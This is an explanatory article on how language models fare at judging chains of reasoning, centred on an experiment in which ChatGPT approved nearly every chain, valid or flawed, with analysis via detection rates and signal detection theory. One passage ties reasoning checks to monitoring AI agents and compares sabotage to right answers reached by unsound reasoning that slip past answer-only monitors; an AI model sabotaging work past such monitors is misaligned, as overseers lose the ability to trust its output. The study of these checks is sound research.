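# Why language models fail to check a whole chain of reasoning at once, and what accuracy near chance shows

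## What does it mean to check a chain of reasoning?

A large language model is a program that continues a text, and developers train it to answer questions. A model usually does better on a question that takes several steps if it writes out the steps before giving the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called these written steps a chain of thought, which they defined as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". When they put eight worked examples before each question, PaLM 540B, a large Google model, reached the best accuracy then recorded on GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems, with no further training.

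A person can check written reasoning for mistakes, and so can a language model, even the one that wrote it. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) tried this with ChatGPT in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and it approved nearly every chain, sound or unsound. The meaning of that result depends on what counts as a mistake and how the checker's verdicts are scored.

### Steps, premises and validity

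A step is one piece of the chain, typically a sentence or a paragraph, and where it starts and ends is a convention. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that the layout of a chain depends heavily on the model's training texts, so a step may contain one calculation in one model's chain and four in another's.

The premises of a step are the statements from which it should follow. Ling and colleagues define a step's full premises as the question, any background that comes with it, and every earlier step in the chain. The minimal premises are only the statements that the step needs, which for most steps are far fewer. The question in one of their problems is how much rain fell in April, given that 0.81 inches fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The step "0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46" needs only those two facts about rain. The difference is larger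 in longer solutions, where a tenth step's full premises include nine earlier steps, of which it may use one or two.

A step is valid if it follows logically from its premises. Ling and colleagues also allow a step to use common knowledge. If Marin eats four apples a day and the question is how many he eats in November, a step may use the fact that November has 30 days, even though the problem doesn't mention it. A step that uses 29 days instead is invalid.

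Validity is whether a step follows from the steps before it. In Lee and Hockenmaier's example, the earlier steps state that Albert Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76. The step "Einstein died in 1965" is then invalid, because those premises imply 1955. A reader can tell that the step is invalid without looking up when Einstein died.

Ling and colleagues write V(s) = 1 for a valid step and V(s) = 0 for an invalid one. For a chain S with n steps, the rule is:

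V(S) = V(s₁) AND V(s₂) AND … AND V(sₙ)

A chain of reasoning is valid if every step is valid, and flawed otherwise. If each valid step is scored 1 and each invalid step 0, the chain's score is the product of the step scores. A chain with nineteen valid steps and one invalid step therefore scores 0.

The standard is strict because each step in a deduction depends on the conclusions of earlier steps. Suppose the problem is to find y when √(y − 1) = 4. Squaring both sides gives y − 1 = 16, so y = 17. Now suppose the chain has y − 1 = 8 instead, because 4² was miscalculated as 8. The next step, y = 9, is an accumulation error, meaning that it follows correctly from an earlier step that is wrong. Someone who checked only the last two lines would find no mistake, but the chain gives no reason to believe that y is 9.

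*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how programs can learn to check chains of reasoning, defines a checker that must decide whether the newest step is a valid inference from the problem and the preceding steps, *assuming those steps are correct*. Once the chain contains a faulty step, the checker may give any verdict on the steps after it. Those later verdicts can't change the result for the whole chain, because under the conjunction rule a chain passes only if every step passes, and the faulty step has already failed.

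Other researchers define errors differently. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for the first *false* step in solutions to physics problems. They did not count a plausible claim without full justification as an error, or an approach that was tried and dropped, but they did count any false statement made along the way. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, score a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but details are missing or slightly wrong, and 0 if it is fundamentally broken. One group may therefore accept a chain that another would count as flawed, so error rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

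### A right answer from wrong reasoning

When there is an answer key, a few lines of code can compare a final answer with it. That comparison can't replace a check of the reasoning, as an example from Ling and colleagues shows.

Jerry has a six-sided die. By how many percentage points does his chance of rolling above 3 exceed his chance of rolling two even numbers in a row? Three of the six faces are greater than 3, so the chance of rolling above 3 is 1/2. The chance of an even number is also 1/2, so the chance of two in a row is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The difference is 1/4, or 25 percentage points.

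The chain from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT in the study, went like this:

1. Two of the six outcomes are greater than 3, so the probability is 2/6 = 1/3.
2. Three outcomes out of 36 give two even numbers (2-4, 4-6 and 6-2), so the probability is 3/36 = 1/12.
3. The difference is 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4, or 25%.

Step 1 is wrong because 4, 5 and 6 are all greater than 3. Step 2 leaves out six of the nine pairs of even numbers, among them 2-2 and 4-2. Step 3 is correct arithmetic on two wrong numbers. By the rule above, V(S) = 0 AND 0 AND 1 = 0. The final answer is still right because each probability is too small by 1/6, and the subtraction cancels the two errors. An automatic grader would award full marks because the chain's answer, 25, matches the answer key.

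A wrong final answer shows, at least in principle, that the chain contains a mistake, because valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. Ling and colleagues found at least one mistake in the steps whenever the final answer was wrong. In practice, this inference depends on the answer key being correct. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems, and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or physically defective.

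Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, call lucky chains flawed positives, meaning solutions with the right answer and at least one logically invalid step. These made up 20% to 40% of the right-answer solutions that three openly available models gave to a set of mathematics problems. The figure depends on the judge, which was itself a language model. Ding and colleagues found that several other models in that role objected to trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions. Lee and Hockenmaier cite 51.8% for olympiad-level problems in ProcessBench, a test set from 2024.

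Stronger models also reach right answers through chains that contain errors, but most of the errors do less damage. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error. In 22 of those, the argument for the answer was still valid, because the model had corrected the error, made it in a branch it later abandoned, or made it in a side remark, or because the result did not depend on the wrong number. The other two had no valid argument for the answer. One of them was about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The chain argued that the frequency goes down because the *amplitude* falls. The frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass, but the chain gave no valid reason for that.

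People also find it harder to judge steps than answers. In a pilot for the same study, six annotators read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% of the time on whether the chain contained an error, and only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one.

A valid chain may still misrepresent how the model got its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates validity from faithfulness, which is whether the chain reflects the information the model relied on. One can probe for faithfulness by altering a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes. A checker that only reads the finished chain can judge its validity but has no such evidence about its faithfulness.

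### Two kinds of check and two rates

Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking validity mechanically where possible, for example by recomputing the arithmetic or running a formal proof through a proof checker. Much reasoning in ordinary language can't be checked this way, so a person or a language model has to read it. There are two main ways to give a language model this task.

In a whole-chain check, the model receives the question and the complete chain in one request and returns a single verdict on the whole chain. Ling and colleagues used the prompt "Do you think the above reasoning process is correct?", followed by an instruction to think step by step. This is still a whole-chain check, even if the model goes through the steps one by one in its reply, because it receives the entire chain at once and has to give only one verdict. Some researchers, such as Yeadon and colleagues, also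 ask for the position of the first error.

In a step-by-step check, the model judges each step separately, and a simple program passes the chain only if every step passes (the conjunction rule). The model may see each step with its full premises or with only its minimal premises. A long chain needs many verdicts, so mistakes can add up.

Either kind of check can be zero-shot or few-shot. A zero-shot prompt gives the task without worked examples, while a few-shot prompt includes one or more. For a checker, a worked example is a chain or a step together with a sample verdict on it. The same terms apply to prompts for solving problems. Wei and colleagues used a few-shot prompt with eight examples, but according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the zero-shot instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to set off a chain of thought.

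To find out how good a checker is, researchers give it chains whose validity people have already established. Four outcomes are possible:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid chain** | correct | false alarm |
| **Flawed chain** | missed error | correct |

The pass rate is the share of valid chains that the checker accepts, and the detection rate is the share of flawed chains that it rejects. For example, a checker that accepts 45 of 50 valid chains and rejects 20 of 50 flawed ones has a pass rate of 90% and a detection rate of 40%. Both rates are needed to judge a checker, since one that accepts every chain has a pass rate of 100% but a detection rate of 0%. Yeadon and colleagues call the pass rate specificity and the detection rate sensitivity, which are the statistical terms.

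Balcan and colleagues argue that accepting a bad step is usually worse than rejecting a good one, because a system can build on an error it has accepted, while after rejecting a good step it can ask for another attempt.

### Who relies on these checks

People use language models to grade other models' answers, especially for tasks such as proofs, where there may be no final number to compare. Developers also use these verdicts in training. If a model is rewarded for the final answer alone, the dice chain gets as much reward as a correct solution. Ding and colleagues observed this in a training run, where accuracy rose but the share of flawed positives stayed at around 30%. When they used a second model to detect such solutions and penalised them, results on a competition mathematics test improved. Shao and colleagues trained a proof-writing model on the scores of a model that reads whole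 proofs. When the checker in such a set-up accepts a flawed proof, training encourages the model to write more proofs like it.

Checking reasoning is also a way to supervise AI systems at work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a typical setup in which one frontier AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Yeadon and colleagues compare sabotage to a lucky solution in physics, since in both the output can look acceptable although the process behind it is unsound. A monitor that checks only the conclusion would miss both. The errors Yeadon and colleagues collected were ordinary mistakes, not attempts by a model to get past a monitor.

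## What happened when ChatGPT was asked to check whole chains?

Ling and colleagues presented their paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. Most of it is about checking reasoning step by step, and the whole-chain check was a preliminary experiment.

### The test chains

Ling and colleagues had ChatGPT write out its reasoning on questions from six public datasets, and human annotators decided which chains were valid. For each dataset, the researchers then randomly drew 50 valid chains and 50 flawed ones, 600 in all.

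The datasets vary a lot in difficulty. The last column below gives the share of questions that ChatGPT answered correctly when Ling and colleagues took ten chains per question and used the most common answer.

| Dataset | What a question asks for | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AddSub | The answer to a school word problem about adding and subtracting | 92% |
| GSM8K | The answer to a school word problem with several steps of arithmetic | 88% |
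| Last Letters | The last letters of a list of words, joined together | 82% |
| AQuA | The right option in a harder, multiple-choice mathematics problem | 70% |
| Date | A calendar date, worked out from clues | 70% |
| MATH | A number or formula that solves a problem in, say, geometry or number theory | 36% |

In one date question, yesterday was 22 February 2012 and the task is to give the date one week from today. The answer is 1 March, because 2012 was a leap year. The answer to a Last Letters question about "green apple" would be "ne".

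The researchers chose to use equal numbers of valid and flawed chains, but the proportions would differ in ordinary use. ChatGPT rarely makes mistakes on AddSub, so a checker there would receive far fewer flawed chains than valid ones, while on MATH it would probably receive more. With an even split, a checker that accepts every chain scores exactly 50%.

### The zero-shot result

In the zero-shot version, ChatGPT received a question and a complete chain, followed by "Do you think the above reasoning process is correct?" and "Let's think step by step."

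The table gives the results for this prompt and for a second prompt with two worked examples. Accuracy is the average of the pass rate and the detection rate.

| Dataset | Zero-shot pass rate | Zero-shot detection rate | Zero-shot accuracy | Two-shot pass rate | Two-shot detection rate | Two-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98% | 4% | 51% | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| AQuA | 96% | 6% | 51% | 96% | 4% | 50% |
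| MATH | 100% | 4% | 52% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| AddSub | 98% | 2% | 50% | 92% | 6% | 49% |
| Date | 98% | 4% | 51% | 100% | 26% | 63% |
| Last Letters | 100% | 4% | 52% | 96% | 6% | 51% |

With the zero-shot prompt, ChatGPT accepted 295 of the 300 valid chains and 288 of the 300 flawed ones. Ling and colleagues report that it "persistently" answered "Correct" to most chains.

It did this on every dataset. If ChatGPT had missed errors mainly because the mathematics was too hard, it should have caught more on AddSub, where it could solve nine problems in ten, than on MATH, where it could solve about one in three. It caught one of the 50 flawed chains on AddSub and two on MATH. This comparison isn't quite fair, since the flawed AddSub chains come mostly from the few problems that gave ChatGPT trouble. But Last Letters needs no mathematics. A person can check those chains by looking at the ends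 of the words, and ChatGPT accepted 48 of the 50 flawed ones.

Mistakes in the human labels could not explain the result, even if they were as common as disagreements between annotators. In the physics pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators disagreed 14% of the time. If about the same share of the chains labelled flawed were really valid, roughly 43 of the 50 on each dataset would still contain a mistake, but ChatGPT rejected at most three.

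### Two worked examples

To show the model what a good check looks like, Ling and colleagues wrote a prompt with two school word problems, each with a solution and a sample review. They told the model that it was a math teacher and asked it to check the answer step by step and finish with "yes" or "no".

The first example is flawed. Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some to Denny and now has 12, and the question is how many he gave away. The solution adds the two numbers:

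20 + 12 = 34

The sample review checks the solution line by line. It approves the statements that Jason started with 20 lollipops and had 12 afterwards. It then rejects the last line, because Jason gave away the difference, 20 − 12 = 8. The review ends with "No, the reasoning process is incorrect."

That last line also gets the sum wrong, since 20 + 12 is 32, not 34. The sample teacher's review criticizes only the choice of operation. The researchers may have made this second mistake by accident or included it deliberately. Either way, a prompt meant to teach error-finding leaves a false calculation uncorrected.

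The second example is valid. Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each. In the solution, the bagels cost $15, leaving her $8. The review approves all four lines and ends with "Yes, the reasoning process is correct."

These examples made little difference. The detection rate over all six datasets rose from 4% to 7%, and the whole rise came from the date problems. On the other five datasets, ChatGPT rejected 9 of the 250 flawed chains with examples, compared with 10 without them. It also rejected 9 of the 250 valid chains, up from 4, so on these datasets it was now as likely to reject a valid chain as a flawed one.

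On AddSub, for example, ChatGPT rejected two more flawed chains than before but also three more valid ones, so its accuracy fell from 50% to 49%.

### Why did the examples help so little?

Ling and colleagues did not vary the examples in this prompt, so any answer is conjecture. But worked examples don't always help. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) compares eleven openly available models with and without examples in the prompt. Five scored lower with examples, whichever mix they got. One version of Llama 3.1 fell from 93.6% without examples to 85.6% with the best mix. Others improved greatly, including one Qwen2.5 model that rose from 79.1% to 99.2%.

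One possibility is that the lollipop example is too easy. Jason can't have given away 34 lollipops when he had only 20, so a reader can reject the answer without checking any of the steps. The mistakes in ChatGPT's own chains are often less obvious, as in the dice problem, where the final answer is correct. *Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?* (2023) offers some support from problem-solving. It describes cases where correct examples led a model to a wrong answer, and in most of them the examples were either too unlike the test question or so easy that the model treated the question as easier than it was.

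The AddSub results count against the idea that the example was too unlike the test questions. The lollipop problem resembles those in AddSub, with a few short sentences and one subtraction. If ChatGPT had needed examples similar to the test questions, the prompt should have worked best on AddSub, but ChatGPT caught 3 flawed chains out of 50 there. The example may still have been too easy, because a problem can resemble the test questions while its solution contains a much cruder error than the chains being checked.

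The order of the examples may also have mattered. The last review in the prompt before ChatGPT's own task ended in "Yes", and language models sometimes favour the answer in the most recent example. This could have offset some of the benefit of the flawed example, but it can't explain why ChatGPT accepted so many flawed chains, since ChatGPT accepted just as many with no examples. Swapping the two examples would be an easy way to test whether their order mattered.

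Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT could learn from an example when checking reasoning. When Ling and colleagues had it judge single steps, each with only the premises it needed, adding one worked example raised the average detection rate from 31% to 54%. That example ended in "no". The result is consistent with the idea that the final verdict in the prompt matters, but it doesn't settle whether it does, because the task also differed from checking a whole chain.

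The two whole-chain prompts also differ in more than their examples. Only the two-shot prompt mentions a math teacher and asks for a closing "yes" or "no". It also introduces its examples as math questions, which poorly describes the task of joining the last letters of words. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered accuracy, and the experiment measures only their combined effect.

### The exception for date problems

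On date problems, the number of flawed chains that ChatGPT rejected rose from 2 to 13 out of 50. If the true rates were equal, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, though, because this gap was picked as the largest among six datasets.

ChatGPT also accepted all 50 valid date chains, one more than before. The examples seem to have helped it tell valid date chains from flawed ones, though it still accepted 37 of the 50 flawed chains. If the examples had only made it more inclined to reject chains, it should have rejected some valid ones too.

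The lollipop example may have helped with dates because it happened to show the right kind of mistake. Its solution adds where it should subtract, and a date chain can fail in a similar way by counting forwards instead of back, or by starting from yesterday instead of today. But an AddSub chain can also add where it should subtract, and there was almost no gain on AddSub. Sorting the flawed date chains by type of error and seeing which ones ChatGPT caught would test this explanation.

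Another possibility is that ChatGPT's verdicts on dates were unusually sensitive to the prompt. The step-by-step checks by Ling and colleagues suggest this. With one worked example, ChatGPT accepted 90% of the valid date chains when given only the minimal premises, but 26% when given the full premises. The same change did not affect the pass rate on AddSub or Last Letters. If verdicts on dates vary this much, the gain from two examples may depend on the wording and might disappear with a different pair of examples.

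### How the researchers read the replies

ChatGPT answered in ordinary prose, so Ling and colleagues needed a rule for turning each reply into a verdict. They kept only the last sentence and searched it for words such as "yes" or "no". Some replies ended with a phrase such as "not applicable" instead of a direct answer, and the researchers counted those as "yes".

They may not have used this rule for the whole-chain checks. They describe it as their general procedure for deductive verification and don't mention whole-chain checks there. If they did use it, undecided replies counted as approvals, which would have raised the pass rate and lowered the detection rate.

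The zero-shot results are the more likely of the two to include scoring errors, because that prompt never asks for a "yes" or "no". A reply could go through the lollipop solution, explain that the correct operation is subtraction, and end with "So Jason gave Denny 8 lollipops." Searching the last sentence for "no" would miss this objection. The paper doesn't describe the rule in enough detail to tell whether such a reply would have counted as an approval.

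The two-shot results suggest that the effect was small on most datasets. The instructions in that prompt are to end with "yes" or "no", and both sample reviews do so. If many objections had gone uncounted in the zero-shot version, the detection rate should have jumped with the two-shot prompt, but it did so on only one of the six datasets, again the date problems. Another conjecture about those problems is that ChatGPT had already noticed some of the errors in the zero-shot version, and the second prompt led it to state a verdict. The original replies would show whether this is true.

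### Other limits of the experiment

Each percentage in the results is based on 50 chains, so a single verdict changes it by two points. Two rejections out of 50 are compatible with a true detection rate between about 0.5% and 14%, so the small differences between datasets, such as 2% on AddSub and 6% on AQuA, mean very little. The overall figure is more precise, since 12 rejections out of 300 are compatible with a zero-shot detection rate between about 2% and 7%.

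ChatGPT's verdict on the same chain can also vary between runs. Ling and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which lets the model sometimes choose a less likely next word. This matters little for the overall pattern, but it is another reason not to conclude much from one or two chains.

The figures group together flawed chains with a wrong final answer and flawed chains with a right one. This matters because a checker can catch an error either by examining the steps or by solving the problem again and comparing answers. The second method works on the lollipop solution, and the sample review partly uses it when it works out that the answer should be 8. It fails on the dice chain because a new solution would also give 25%. The combined figures therefore do not show whether ChatGPT's few detections came from one kind of chain or both.

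ChatGPT also wrote the chains it judged, so when it checked a solution, it may have repeated the misunderstanding that caused the error. In one example from Ling and colleagues, a problem asks how many pennies Melanie has, and ChatGPT converted her quarters into pennies and added them in. Their step-by-step method could not detect this misreading either. Testing chains from people or other models would show how much shared misunderstandings contributed to its checking errors, but all 600 chains came from ChatGPT.

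Most of the problems were short. A solution to an AddSub or GSM8K question usually fits in a few lines, and even the MATH solutions are much shorter than a research proof. ChatGPT still failed on these short texts, but the experiment did not measure how length affects checking.

The experiment also did not test why ChatGPT failed. Ling and colleagues suspected irrelevant premises and tangled dependencies between steps, but ChatGPT was always given the complete chain. Testing either explanation would require changing the number of premises or the way the steps depend on each other, then checking whether the detection rate changes.

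The whole-chain figures cover only one model. GPT-4 was already available, and Ling and colleagues mention that it also wrote flawed chains with right answers, but they did not report how well it checked complete chains. Repeating the experiment on the original model is now difficult. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by then the name referred to a later version than the 2023 one. The prompts are public, so anyone can try them on a newer model.

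## What does an accuracy of 50% say about the checker?

ChatGPT scored about 50% on equal numbers of valid and flawed chains because it labeled nearly all of them "Correct", which was right for the valid chains and wrong for the flawed ones. Random guessing would also score about 50%, but it would reject about 150 of the 300 valid chains, and ChatGPT rejected only five.

### Three ways to score 50%

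A checker's accuracy depends on its two rates and on the mix of chains in the test:

accuracy = (share valid × pass rate) + (share flawed × detection rate)

On a balanced test, half the chains are correct and half are incorrect, so accuracy is 50% whenever the share of correct chains the checker accepts and the share of incorrect chains it rejects add up to 100%. The table compares ChatGPT's zero-shot results on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, with those of three checkers that never read the chain.

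| Checker | Pass rate | Detection rate | Accuracy, 50% valid | Accuracy, 90% valid | Accuracy, 10% valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always says "Correct" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Always objects | 0% | 100% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| ChatGPT on GSM8K | 98% | 4% | 51% | 88.6% | 13.4% |

The balanced test can't tell the first three apart by accuracy, but the two rates do so at once.

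Models can also get similar scores above 50% while making opposite errors. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two small models on a test of whether to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, at 0.65 and 0.64. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on examples that need the tool and its accuracy on examples that don't, regardless of how many there are of each. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. To improve, Gemma would have to call the tool more often and Phi less often.

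### What is a verdict worth?

On a set where 90% of the chains are valid, ChatGPT would score 88.6%, less than the 90% a checker would get by accepting every chain. The 88.6% would look respectable in a report, even though ChatGPT would miss 96 of every 100 flawed chains.

For someone reading a verdict, a more useful figure is how much the verdict changes the chance that the chain is valid. On the balanced GSM8K test, ChatGPT accepted 49 valid chains and 48 flawed ones. A chain it called "Correct" therefore had a 50.5% chance (49/97) of being valid, compared with 50% before the check. Two of its three rejections were right, which is better than chance but doesn't help a user judge the other 97 chains.

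Rejections would be less reliable on a set with more valid chains. If 900 of 1,000 chains were valid, a checker with the same rates would reject 18 valid chains and 4 flawed ones, so more than four in five of its rejections would be wrong. Its approvals would be right 90.2% of the time, almost entirely because 90% of the chains were valid.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend judging a checker by a statistic called Youden's J:

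J = pass rate + detection rate − 1

J is 0 for a checker whose verdicts are unrelated to validity and 1 for a perfect one. When a checker is used to compare two models, the difference it measures is the real difference multiplied by J. On GSM8K, ChatGPT accepted 98% of valid chains and rejected 4% of invalid ones, so its J was 0.98 + 0.04 − 1 = 0.02. Suppose one model writes valid chains 90% of the time and another 40% of the time. A checker with ChatGPT's rates would accept 97.8% of the first model's chains and 96.8% of the second's, so a real gap of 50 percentage points would appear as a gap of one.

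Ordinary accuracy can also lead developers to pick the wrong checker. Collot and colleagues describe two checkers that looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. The first caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms. The second caught only 47 but raised fewer false alarms, 69. It therefore had higher accuracy (90% against 85%) but lower balanced accuracy (75% against 81%). Balanced accuracy is the better guide for comparing how often different models break the rules. A team that pays a person to review every alarm might still reasonably prefer the second checker.

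### Discrimination and the threshold

J measures how much the verdicts differ between valid and flawed chains. It can be low because the checker can't tell the two kinds apart, or because it can but still accepts nearly all of both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, has a separate measure for each of these causes.

The theory treats a checker as if it scored every chain for how sound it looks and accepted those scoring above some threshold. In the simplest version, the scores of valid chains and the scores of flawed chains form two bell curves of the same width. d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination and is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, measures response bias and is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres.

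Both can be calculated from two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(share of valid chains accepted) − z(share of flawed chains accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of valid chains accepted) + z(share of flawed chains accepted)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. ChatGPT accepted 98% of the valid GSM8K chains and 96% of the flawed ones, so:

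d′ = 2.05 − 1.75 = 0.30

c = −½ × (2.05 + 1.75) = −1.90

A negative c here means a lean towards acceptance, and −1.90 is a very strong lean. (The sign is a convention. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, count rejection as the response, so for them a negative c means a lean towards rejection.)

A d′ of 0.3 is poor. Moving the threshold alone to the midpoint would raise the checker's accuracy from 51% to 56%, because it would accept 56% of valid chains and reject 56% of flawed ones. A threshold strict enough to catch 90% of flawed chains would pass only about 16% of valid ones.

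*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested three openly available models on solutions from ProcessBench. One of them, Ministral-3-14B, leaned the opposite way from ChatGPT. It rejected 97% of the flawed solutions but also 69% of the valid ones, for a balanced accuracy of 64%. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.4, and with a threshold at the midpoint the model would score about 75%. Much of Ministral's error therefore came from response bias, which a change of threshold could fix. On the GSM8K estimate, ChatGPT had both a severe response bias and poor discrimination, so correcting the bias alone would have raised its accuracy only slightly.

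### How much can 50 chains establish?

The estimate of 0.3 is very uncertain because it is based on only one rejected valid chain and two rejected flawed ones. Catching two of 50 flawed chains is compatible with a true detection rate of roughly 1% to 13%, using the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a percentage. (The slightly wider range given earlier comes from the more cautious Clopper–Pearson method.) With two worked examples, ChatGPT caught none of the 50 flawed MATH chains, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. Measuring a rate near 4% to within two percentage points would require about 370 flawed chains.

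The uncertainty in d′ is worse because it combines the errors of both rates, and when a rate is near 0% or 100%, a single chain changes z a lot. A rough 95% interval for ChatGPT's d′ on GSM8K runs from −0.7 to 1.3. At −0.7, the checker would on average rate flawed chains as sounder than valid ones, while at 1.3 it would score about 75% with a neutral threshold.

ChatGPT accepted all 50 valid chains on MATH, so d′ can't be computed directly, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual remedy, also used by Chen and colleagues, is the log-linear correction, which adds half a chain to each count of acceptances and one chain to each total. This gives a d′ of about 0.7 on MATH and 0.2 on GSM8K. The results on the two datasets differ by one valid chain, so the gap is no reason to think that ChatGPT was a better judge of harder mathematics.

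Pooling the six datasets gives a better estimate, a d′ of about 0.4 with an interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. The 17 rejections, taken alone, are also weak evidence that ChatGPT can tell valid chains from flawed ones at all. If it had rejected chains without regard to validity, each rejection would have been equally likely to fall on a valid or a flawed chain. It rejected 5 valid chains and 12 flawed ones, and 17 coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

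These intervals also assume that the two bell curves have the same width. Cacioli (2026) tested that assumption in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* on three small models that answered trivia questions. The score was the probability each model gave its own answer. In all 42 conditions, the curve for incorrect answers was narrower, at roughly 0.5 to 0.9 times the width of the curve for correct ones.

Nobody knows whether this holds for judgements of reasoning, but it would matter a great deal for ChatGPT, whose threshold lies far into the tail of both curves. If the ratio were 0.6 and valid chains were the more varied group, ChatGPT's GSM8K rates would imply a discrimination of about +1.2 on the adjusted scale that Cacioli uses. If flawed chains were the more varied group, the same rates would imply about −0.6. One pair of extreme rates can show that a checker leans strongly towards acceptance, but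 not how well it would discriminate at other thresholds.

### Does a low detection rate mean that the information is missing?

A yes-or-no verdict discards most of the information a score might contain. A checker with a d′ of 2 would get 84% of chains right with a neutral threshold. If its threshold for accepting a chain were so low that it caught only 4% of flawed chains, it would reject about one valid chain in 11,000. On 50 valid and 50 flawed chains, it would most likely accept all the valid ones and about 48 of the flawed ones, which are exactly ChatGPT's figures on MATH.

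The other datasets make it unlikely that ChatGPT has so much hidden ability to tell valid chains from invalid ones. ChatGPT rejected five of 300 valid chains, and this imaginary checker would almost never reject one. A few of those rejections could have other causes, such as a wrong human label or the randomness in ChatGPT's replies, so the argument is not conclusive.

It also assumes a sliding score. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses a different model of a lenient judge. With some probability the judge gives the right verdict, and otherwise it marks the answer correct with a fixed probability, called the leniency bias. A leniency bias of 0.5 would be neutral. For language models grading trivia answers, it was 0.99 for Llama-2 70B and 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo.

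ChatGPT's GSM8K figures fit this account if it gave the right verdict on 2% of chains for good reason and said "Correct" to 98% of the rest. Moving a threshold would then not improve its accuracy. Without the leniency, ChatGPT would guess evenly on the remaining chains and still score 51% on a balanced test, whereas the bell curves predict 56%. We can't tell from the verdicts alone which account is right, but other tests could settle it.

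A researcher can get graded scores from the checker by asking for its confidence from 0 to 100, or by reading the probabilities it assigns to "Correct" and "Incorrect" as its next word. Any score can be used as the threshold for accepting a chain, so one experiment shows how often the checker would accept valid and flawed chains at many thresholds. These results are often summarized by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid chain gets a higher score than a randomly chosen flawed one. A checker that said "Correct" every time could still have an AUC of 0.9 if it was 99% sure of valid chains and 90% sure of most flawed ones. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that these scores, at least, carry no information about validity.

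Dong and colleagues used this idea to tell a permissive model from one that ignores the situation. They asked about the same tool in two situations, such as a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. A permissive model may answer "Yes" to both but give "Yes" a larger margin over "No" in the dry room. A model that ignores the situation gives "Yes" the same margin in both rooms. For chains of reasoning, the equivalent pair would be a valid solution and a copy with one altered step.

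In a forced-choice test, the model sees a valid chain and a flawed chain for the same question and has to say which is valid. It can't approve both, so a general lean towards approval has no effect. Assuming bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 0.3 corresponds to 58% correct choices and a d′ of 2 to 92%, a difference that would show up clearly in 50 pairs.

Each pair of chains should appear in both orders, because a model may prefer whichever chain comes first. Both chains should reach the same final answer, or the model can solve the problem itself and choose by the answer. Even then the task is easier than checking one chain, since comparing the two shows where they differ. In the trivia study by Cacioli, the models picked the right answer out of four 80% to 98% of the time, and forced choice gave consistently higher estimates of discrimination than confidence scores did.

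A stricter checker should catch more errors, but the change in its pass rate helps show whether it got better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones or only shifted its threshold. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a basic prompt with one that told the model to be more critical, and counted an error as caught only if the model named the first wrong step. On GSM8K solutions, the stricter prompt led the small model Qwen3-1.7B to catch 22% of errors instead of 18%, but its pass rate fell from 96% to 77%, so it mostly became harsher. On MATH solutions, the larger Qwen3-8B caught 67% instead of 58%, and its pass rate rose slightly, from 83% to 85%, so it got better at telling the solutions apart.

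Zhou and colleagues also shifted the threshold by changing the model's internal activity. They compared the activity of Qwen3-8B just before it wrongly accepted a step with its activity just before it rightly rejected one, and added the difference while the model checked new solutions. At the best setting, this cut the number of missed errors on MATH problems by a third. In one case, the model had accepted x + 44 as the simplification of (x − 16 + 100) − 25. After the intervention, it rejected the step and gave the right result, x + 59, so it had already been able to do the arithmetic when it accepted the error.

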